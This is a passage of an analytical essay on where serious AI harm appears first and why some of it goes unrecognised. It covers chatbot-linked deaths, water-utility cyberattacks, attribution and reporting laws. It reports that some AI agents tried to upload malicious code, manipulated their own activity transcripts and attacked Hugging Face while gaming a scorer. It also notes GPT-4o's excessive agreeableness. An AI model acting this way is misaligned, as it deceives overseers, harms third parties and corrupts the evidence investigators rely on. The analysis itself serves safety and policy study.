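The cases in the table involve 17 deaths. Someone who accepts every allegation could reasonably say that AI has already done serious harm, and that waiting for a single large event is arbitrary. People accept that a product can cause a disaster one death at a time. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could turn off during driving and disable the airbags. Each crash looked like an ordinary accident, but the company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

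Opponents can answer that investigators could take the switch apart and show how it failed, whereas ChatGPT gives every user different answers and a suicide usually has several causes. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case and blamed the boy's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use". Eight of the 17 victims died in shootings, where another person chose to kill them. The total is also well short of fifty, even on the plaintiffs' account.

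The total probably misses some deaths, because a family has to find the conversations and hire a lawyer before there is a case. It may also include deaths that would have happened anyway. The closest thing to the ignition switch is GPT-4o, an older model that critics found too eager to agree with users and that features in many of the suits. If a court or an independent study showed that its agreeableness raised the risk of suicide, the scattered deaths would have a common cause. So far, chatbots have probably contributed to some deaths, which supports the hypothesis about where harm appears first, but nobody has shown that they have caused a disaster.

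### When a new component escapes the rules

The 737 MAX is the most obvious problem for the hypothesis, because it flew under one of the strictest safety regimes in the world. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot, relying on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but some of the FAA engineers checking the aircraft didn't know about the change, and the pilots' manual didn't explain the system. When the sensor failed, MCAS kept forcing the nose down, leading to two crashes less than five months apart that killed 346 people.

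MCAS was not AI, but something similar could happen with an AI component. A regime's low f applies only to the parts its inspectors examine properly. If a company describes a new part as a minor change, exposure and harm per use stay as high as before, but the safeguards are nearly as weak as in a new industry. Either crash alone would have passed the fifty-death threshold, which no chatbot conversation could.

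Some medical uses of AI already fall outside the rules. Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases, reached hospitals without FDA approval. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A program sold to plan withdrawal from epilepsy drugs would almost certainly need approval, but a general chatbot that gives the same help doesn't if its maker says it isn't a substitute for a doctor. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to an OpenAI figure in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

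### Old industries with weak defences

Small water utilities, which attackers hit in large numbers in July 2026, are a different kind of counterexample. They are old, and few use much AI. Regulators have tested drinking water for germs and chemicals for generations, but those tests don't cover cybersecurity. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during their inspections, then withdrew the order after several states and water associations sued. In 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected violated basic security requirements, and some still used default passwords.

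Like other small targets, these utilities were protected mostly because they weren't worth a skilled attacker's time. In an invented example, a break-in earns a gang $2,000 but costs $10,000 in skilled labour, so nobody tries. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the gang makes $1,500 per break-in, or $1.5 million from a thousand such utilities.

How long an industry has existed matters less than how long it has had safeguards against the particular danger. The people exposed also include those who never use AI themselves, because an attacker can use it against them.

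### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Defenders can use AI as well, so better tools could make these utilities safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If neither side finds more than N, the expected number is

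A × (N − D) / N

When attacker and defender both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker probably has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that each side finds flaws independently of the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. They think the short-term effect of automation is uncertain, but that defenders would clearly gain if their tools found most flaws faster than programmers created new ones.

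The model also assumes that a defender who finds a flaw fixes it, but a small utility may not. Suppose the utility installs fixes for only 60% of the flaws that defenders find.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if the owner fixes all known flaws | Usable if the owner fixes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 90 | 9 | 41 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 |

In the last column, better tools on both sides leave the utility much worse off than at the start, and defenders get almost none of the promised advantage.

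Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reaches a similar condition using a different method. He collected arguments for each side from earlier writing, without judging whether they were right, and asked how AI would affect them. He concludes that no single answer is possible, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. But he expects AI to strengthen defences overall if defenders can keep up with new flaws and AI does the work reliably. Reliability matters more to defenders than to attackers, since a bad fix can do the same damage as an attack.

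Defenders have a lasting advantage because they design the system. Lohn suggests they slow suspicious connections, require a person to confirm dangerous actions and keep a way to run equipment by hand. He also recommends funding ways to install fixes without shutting systems down, which would help an operator who can't stop the water supply for an update.

Other analysts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall, perhaps because they have different defenders in mind. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI has traditionally helped defenders but that the newest models may give attackers a disproportionate advantage. The Center for AI Safety thinks attackers are already ahead, because networks contain more flaws than defenders can fix in time. An analysis in Lawfare expects automation to make the least difference when states attack large, wealthy organisations,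 which have more data to train their defences on. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could greatly increase the number of attacks on organisations with outdated security.

All of these could be true at once. Better tools may already help a large bank defend itself while they still help the attackers of a town's water utility. In that case, paying someone to install the fixes the utility already has would help it more than paying to find more flaws. The US government is testing this kind of help in Project Watershed 250, a six-month programme for water facilities in Texas, and plans to extend it to the rest of the country if it works.

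## How detection and attribution decide which disasters are recognised

In July 2026 attackers disrupted water facilities across the United States and shut down a small British power plant. By early December, no government had publicly confirmed that AI helped the attackers. In November, a run of outages hit American banks, flights and government networks. Many people blamed AI within days, although officials found no sign of an attack. The first serious AI disaster may therefore not be the first one that people recognise.

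Recognition depends on three questions:

1. Did AI take part in causing the harm?
2. Would the harm have happened without it?
3. Do the authorities and the public accept the answers?

If a gang uses a chatbot to translate its ransom note and then shuts down a hospital with a stolen password, AI was involved, but the harm would have happened without it. If an AI assistant recommends a fatal dose and the hospital blames a tired nurse, the death would not have happened without AI, but nobody recognises its role. People can also blame AI for a disaster in which it played no part.

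It can be impossible to tell whether AI made the difference in a single event, even when its overall effect is clear. Suppose gangs shut down ten hospitals per year before AI tools appeared and fourteen per year afterwards, and nothing else changed. AI caused about four of the fourteen attacks, but if investigators can't tell which four, each attack has a 29% chance of being one that AI made possible. A court that asks whether AI more likely than not made the difference would answer no in all fourteen cases. It would answer yes only if the yearly total exceeded twenty.

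### The first recognised disaster

The first-event formula needs only one more factor. Let qᵢ be the chance that people recognise a disaster in domain i as one that AI caused. Then

P(people recognise domain i first) = rᵢSᵢ(x)qᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼSⱼ(x)qⱼ

Here are two new invented domains:

| Domain | Disasters per year | Share that people recognise | Recognised disasters per year | Chance of happening first | Chance of recognition first |
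|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 20% | 0.06 | 75% | 40% |
| B | 0.10 | 90% | 0.09 | 25% | 60% |

The first AI disaster will probably be in domain A, but the first one people recognise will probably be in domain B. The average wait is two and a half years for the first disaster and almost seven for the first recognised one. An average of 1.7 AI disasters would go unrecognised before the first recognised one, nearly all of them in domain A. A government that counted only recognised disasters would think they were more common in domain B, when they are three times as common in domain A.

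AI's part in most of the disasters it helps cause could go unrecognised even without a cover-up. Suppose investigators look for AI's part in 80% of these disasters, find evidence of it in half of those, and can show that it made a difference in 70% of the cases where they find evidence. If the public accepts 70% of those findings, the overall recognition rate is just under 20%.

Slow investigations widen the gap. If recognising a disaster takes two years in domain A but is immediate in domain B, the chance that B's disaster is recognised first rises from 60% to 67%.

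The calculation should also include false alarms. If two large infrastructure failures a year have nothing to do with AI, and people wrongly blame AI for one in twenty of them, that adds 0.10 false AI disasters a year. This is more than the rate of recognised AI disasters in either domain, and the first event that everyone calls an AI disaster would have a 40% chance of being unrelated to AI.

### What investigators can find in each domain

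Cyberattacks probably offer the best chance of detecting AI's role, because the company that runs the model may have a record of the attack. In 2025 Anthropic found that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to do most of the work in a hacking campaign. In a later breach of nine Mexican government agencies, the speed at which the attackers' code changed was a clear sign that they had used AI.

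However, speed mainly shows that an attack is automated; the Slammer worm spread within minutes without any AI. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no records with a provider, and a good AI-written script can look much like one a person wrote. If people also require proof that a particular government was responsible, as the RAND forecasting question did, even fewer attacks will be recognised as AI disasters.

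A deadly epidemic would be obvious, but AI's part in it could easily stay hidden. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and they don't know where the 1918 influenza began. Even if they proved that somebody had engineered a virus, its genome might not show whether a chatbot had helped.

Older cases show how long it can take to establish the cause of a disaster. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in an Oregon town and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed restaurant workers' hygiene, and the poisoning was recognised as deliberate about a year later, after Rajneesh accused some of his followers. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, enough to pass the fifty-death threshold. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's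 responsibility only in 1992.

AI companies' records could help trace an epidemic to an attacker who used AI, but only if the company kept the conversation and cooperates, and someone connects the conversation to the outbreak. Whether the company kept it may depend on whether its filters flagged it as dangerous, and filters good enough to do that might have stopped the attacker. Connecting the conversation to the outbreak is difficult if the attacker spread the work over several accounts and models. A careful attacker would avoid monitored models altogether.

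After an infrastructure error, investigators can usually examine the equipment, read its logs and question the people who ran it. They may still miss AI's part if they stop at the immediate cause. For example, they might identify a faulty update without asking why the company was installing it in a hurry.

Whether anyone recognises misaligned action depends heavily on the developer, because an outsider may notice the harm without knowing that an AI system caused it. The Center for AI Safety relays a Reuters story that an agent tried to upload malicious code to a software project during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas caught the attempt but thought a person was responsible.

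Developers can usually tell their own agents from people, but their evidence isn't perfect either. In the run-up to the Hugging Face attack, about 100 of OpenAI's agents successfully tested a way to manipulate the transcripts of their own activity. The same method could mislead people investigating an accident, since transcripts are often the best evidence of what an agent did and why.

Military AI may be the hardest for outsiders to judge. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps choose targets. If a strike killed fifty civilians because the software had misidentified a building, the evidence would probably be classified, and the public might hear only that the army had made a mistake.

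### The attacks of July 2026

On July 26 and 27, attackers hit control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Braham's water plant stopped working, and the town asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth lost communication with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations and ran them by hand. Maple Plain kept its water running but declared a local emergency.

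Attackers hit more than 100 water facilities nationwide that month, according to the Center for AI Safety. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, which relays reporting by The Telegraph, reports attacks in 12 states, along with flooding, low water pressure and advice to boil drinking water. None of these accounts reports a death.

Officials were slow to say who was responsible, and they didn't all agree. Minnesota's technology agency called the attacks coordinated because their timing, methods and targets were similar, but couldn't say whether one group had carried them all out. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran. Unnamed American officials also told journalists that the attacks came from Tehran. But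 President Trump said in late July that Iran had "more serious problems" to worry about, according to MundoNow's *Iran Cyberattack Attempts Target U.S. Energy and Telecom Systems* (2026). The FBI was still investigating in early September.

The best official evidence on AI is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August 19 advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are small computers that run machinery such as pumps and valves. The agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that could read and change the memory of Siemens controllers, including in water systems. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

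But the agencies were describing reconnaissance and preparation for later attacks. They didn't mention the July incidents, identify the attackers or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. Concluding that AI helped in July requires assuming that the same group ran both campaigns and was already using AI in July. If each assumption is 60% likely and they are independent, there is only a 36% chance that both are true.

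In September, a journalist asked Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI cyber official, about the bureau's approach after the water attacks. He also spoke about criminals using AI and said, "It's happening now", which could easily have been taken as a reference to those attacks. According to *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026), the FBI later clarified that he had not been referring directly to the water systems, and it declined to comment on them.

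Even proof that the attackers used AI wouldn't show that they needed it. Tenable says CyberAv3ngers has repeatedly broken into small utilities that connect their controllers directly to the internet or run them with consumer remote-access software. American agencies have warned of such attacks since at least 2023, before AI agents could do much hacking. The attackers hit more than 30 systems in two days, which is a better reason to suspect AI because it would have taken a lot of human labour. But a large enough team could have prepared the attacks in advance.

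The British case was even easier to miss. Hackers shut down a power plant for four days in July, but the public learned of it only when The Telegraph reported it in late August. Ynetnews quotes a government source who called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" and said it was far below the size at which generators must report cyber activity.

The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed an incident at a small generator, which he did not name. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that nobody had released any information about how the attack happened. The government statement in LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* says there was no risk to the wider energy system and doesn't mention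 AI.

A reporting threshold based on size works badly against attackers who can hit a hundred small plants at once, because each operator can be below the threshold while the combined loss is well above it. Such a threshold makes sense if the main worry is losing one big plant.

### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, the FAA, banks and the NSA all had problems between November 11 and 17, which gave people reason to suspect a single cause. Officials have given a fairly specific explanation for the flight problems, at least.

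The FAA stopped flights nationwide for about four hours on Friday, November 13. Airlines cancelled more than 9,000 flights that day and nearly 25,000 ran late (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). A contractor had been replacing old copper lines with fibre-optic ones at a remote site. The next day, FAA head Bryan Bedford said there was no evidence of anything nefarious or of any problem related to AI.

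At that point the government didn't know whether the installer had made a mistake or the router was faulty. On December 1 Bedford told Congress that the contractor's new router had been connected to a flawed fibre line (Scripps News, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). He has also warned that the whole system is ageing and under great strain (Mitchell, *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*, 2026). So the most visible failure of the week seems to have had nothing to do with AI.

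The bank and NSA outages are harder to classify. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, and TechRadar both repeat the explanation that AI prompted a rush of updates. Neither provides an official finding, and the flights show that the explanation doesn't fit every outage.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the incidents were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, saw no indication of malicious cyber activity. Neither statement rules out that AI prompted the changes, because fixing a flaw that AI found is also maintenance.

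Cato argues that AI may have prevented something worse, since attackers might have found the same flaws first. That's a good argument against banning the tools, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause of harm. If a rushed fix had shut down a hospital's computers and fifty patients had died, AI would have made a material difference to those deaths even if it had saved more people elsewhere.

Cato also cites reports that automated social media accounts spread conspiracy theories blaming AI during the outages. If those reports are accurate, an attacker or a political campaign could affect which disasters people attribute to AI without causing any of them. Cato was right about the flights, but it has its own reason to emphasise false blame, because it worries that anger at AI will lead to heavy regulation.

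### What would change people's minds

Some people hope that a smaller disaster will persuade governments to act before a much worse one. In 2026 MIRI, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky and Soares lead, set out criteria for such an event and applied them to several possibilities. This table gives its reasoning about two of them in brief:

| What the event needs | Pandemic that AI helped cause | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
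|---|---|---|
| It has to happen | Plausible | Plausible |
| It comes early enough for people to act | Doubtful, because the disease would occupy governments while AI progress continued | Probably, because similar attacks already happen |
| It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it interrupts an essential service |
| It happens suddenly | Yes | Doubtful, because attacks may get worse gradually |
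| It surprises people | Yes | Doubtful, because experts have warned about it for years |
| People think AI caused it | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful, because AI would help fight the disease | Doubtful, because people would want AI defences |

MIRI adds that advocates need to have a workable policy ready, though it leaves this out of its comparisons.

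A high death toll may not be enough for a disaster to be taken seriously. MIRI puts the number of extra deaths during COVID-19 at between 15 and 35 million, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. It also thinks cyberattacks make more of an impression by disrupting daily life than by being technically sophisticated. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline reached only the company's billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline and Americans queued for petrol.

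The two cases of 2026 fit this pattern reasonably well. The grounding of thousands of flights got far more attention than the shutdown of a British power plant, even though hackers caused only the shutdown. The public argument about the water attacks was mostly about Iran, as MIRI would expect, because it thinks a foreign enemy would draw anger that might otherwise be directed at AI. After the November outages, Cato proposed giving defenders better AI.

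MIRI's standard is very demanding, though. It wants governments to stop the development of more general and powerful AI, so an event that leads only to better security counts as a failure. Some smaller responses have followed incidents that killed no one. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called on California to require companies to monitor their most advanced models during training and testing for activity that could get past other people's security controls. Such monitoring wouldn't satisfy MIRI, but it could prevent another break-in. MIRI accepts that several partial steps might lead to effective rules, but it doubts there is enough time.

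Under MIRI's criteria, it's enough for people to believe that AI caused the event, even if it didn't. Belief may be enough for the first few days, but a movement that starts with a false story is fragile. If the flights had been the main argument for new AI laws, opponents could easily have dismissed the laws by citing Bedford's explanation.

### Incident databases and the press

Public incident databases depend mostly on news coverage, and the bias that Hoffmann warned about can reverse the order of two risks. Suppose AI errors kill 100 hospital patients a year and robotaxis kill 20 people. If journalists find out about 2% of the hospital deaths and all the robotaxi deaths, the database will contain 2 hospital deaths and 20 robotaxi deaths.

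Coverage also arrives late. A search of the British press in early August 2026 would have found nothing about the power plant, and a search in September would have found reports of an attack but no evidence on whether AI helped.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI harms. One entry, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises*, covers a 2025 report by CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. The entry is classified as an AI incident on the grounds that criminals' use of AI had directly led to harm. An AI system wrote the summary and the reason for the classification, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

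The entry helps show what journalists were writing about, but readers can't use it to count harms. CrowdStrike's report covers many attackers and victims, while another entry might cover one crashed car. Each counts as one incident, so the total is a poor measure of how often AI does harm.

### What reporting duties add

Companies know about many incidents that no journalist will discover, so some laws now require companies to report them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

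The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as weapons assistance or unsupervised cyberattacks, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in one event.
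- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This doesn't apply in a test designed to provoke such deception.

None of the AI break-ins of 2026 is known to have injured anyone, so most of these categories wouldn't cover them. The Hugging Face attack might fall under the last one, since the agents tried to fool the scoring system and the test was of hacking, not deception, but a lawyer could argue that the attack didn't make a catastrophe more likely. The duty to report is therefore least clear for the incidents from which people could learn the most about misaligned action before anyone dies.

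The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than SB 53. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Once the rules for "high-risk" systems apply, the makers of AI for uses such as critical infrastructure and policing will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. They will normally have 15 days, but only ten for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because a single death can be enough to require a report, the Act is much better than SB 53 at finding harm that accumulates one person at a time. Makers of AI medical devices report deaths and injuries under separate EU rules.

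But under the Act's high-risk rules, the maker has to report only after it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If a power company blames a blackout on an old transformer, it may never tell the maker of its AI controller. Reporting duties also do little about attackers who run an open-weight model privately.

Two separate lists of incidents would let researchers estimate how many incidents both had missed. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year, a press database contains 30, and 12 are on both lists. Journalists found 12 of the companies' 40, or 30%. If their 30 incidents are also 30% of the total, there were about 100, and 42 of them are on neither list. The true total would probably be higher, because dramatic incidents are more likely to get onto both lists. Researchers would have to match individual incidents to make this estimate,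 but California keeps the companies' reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.
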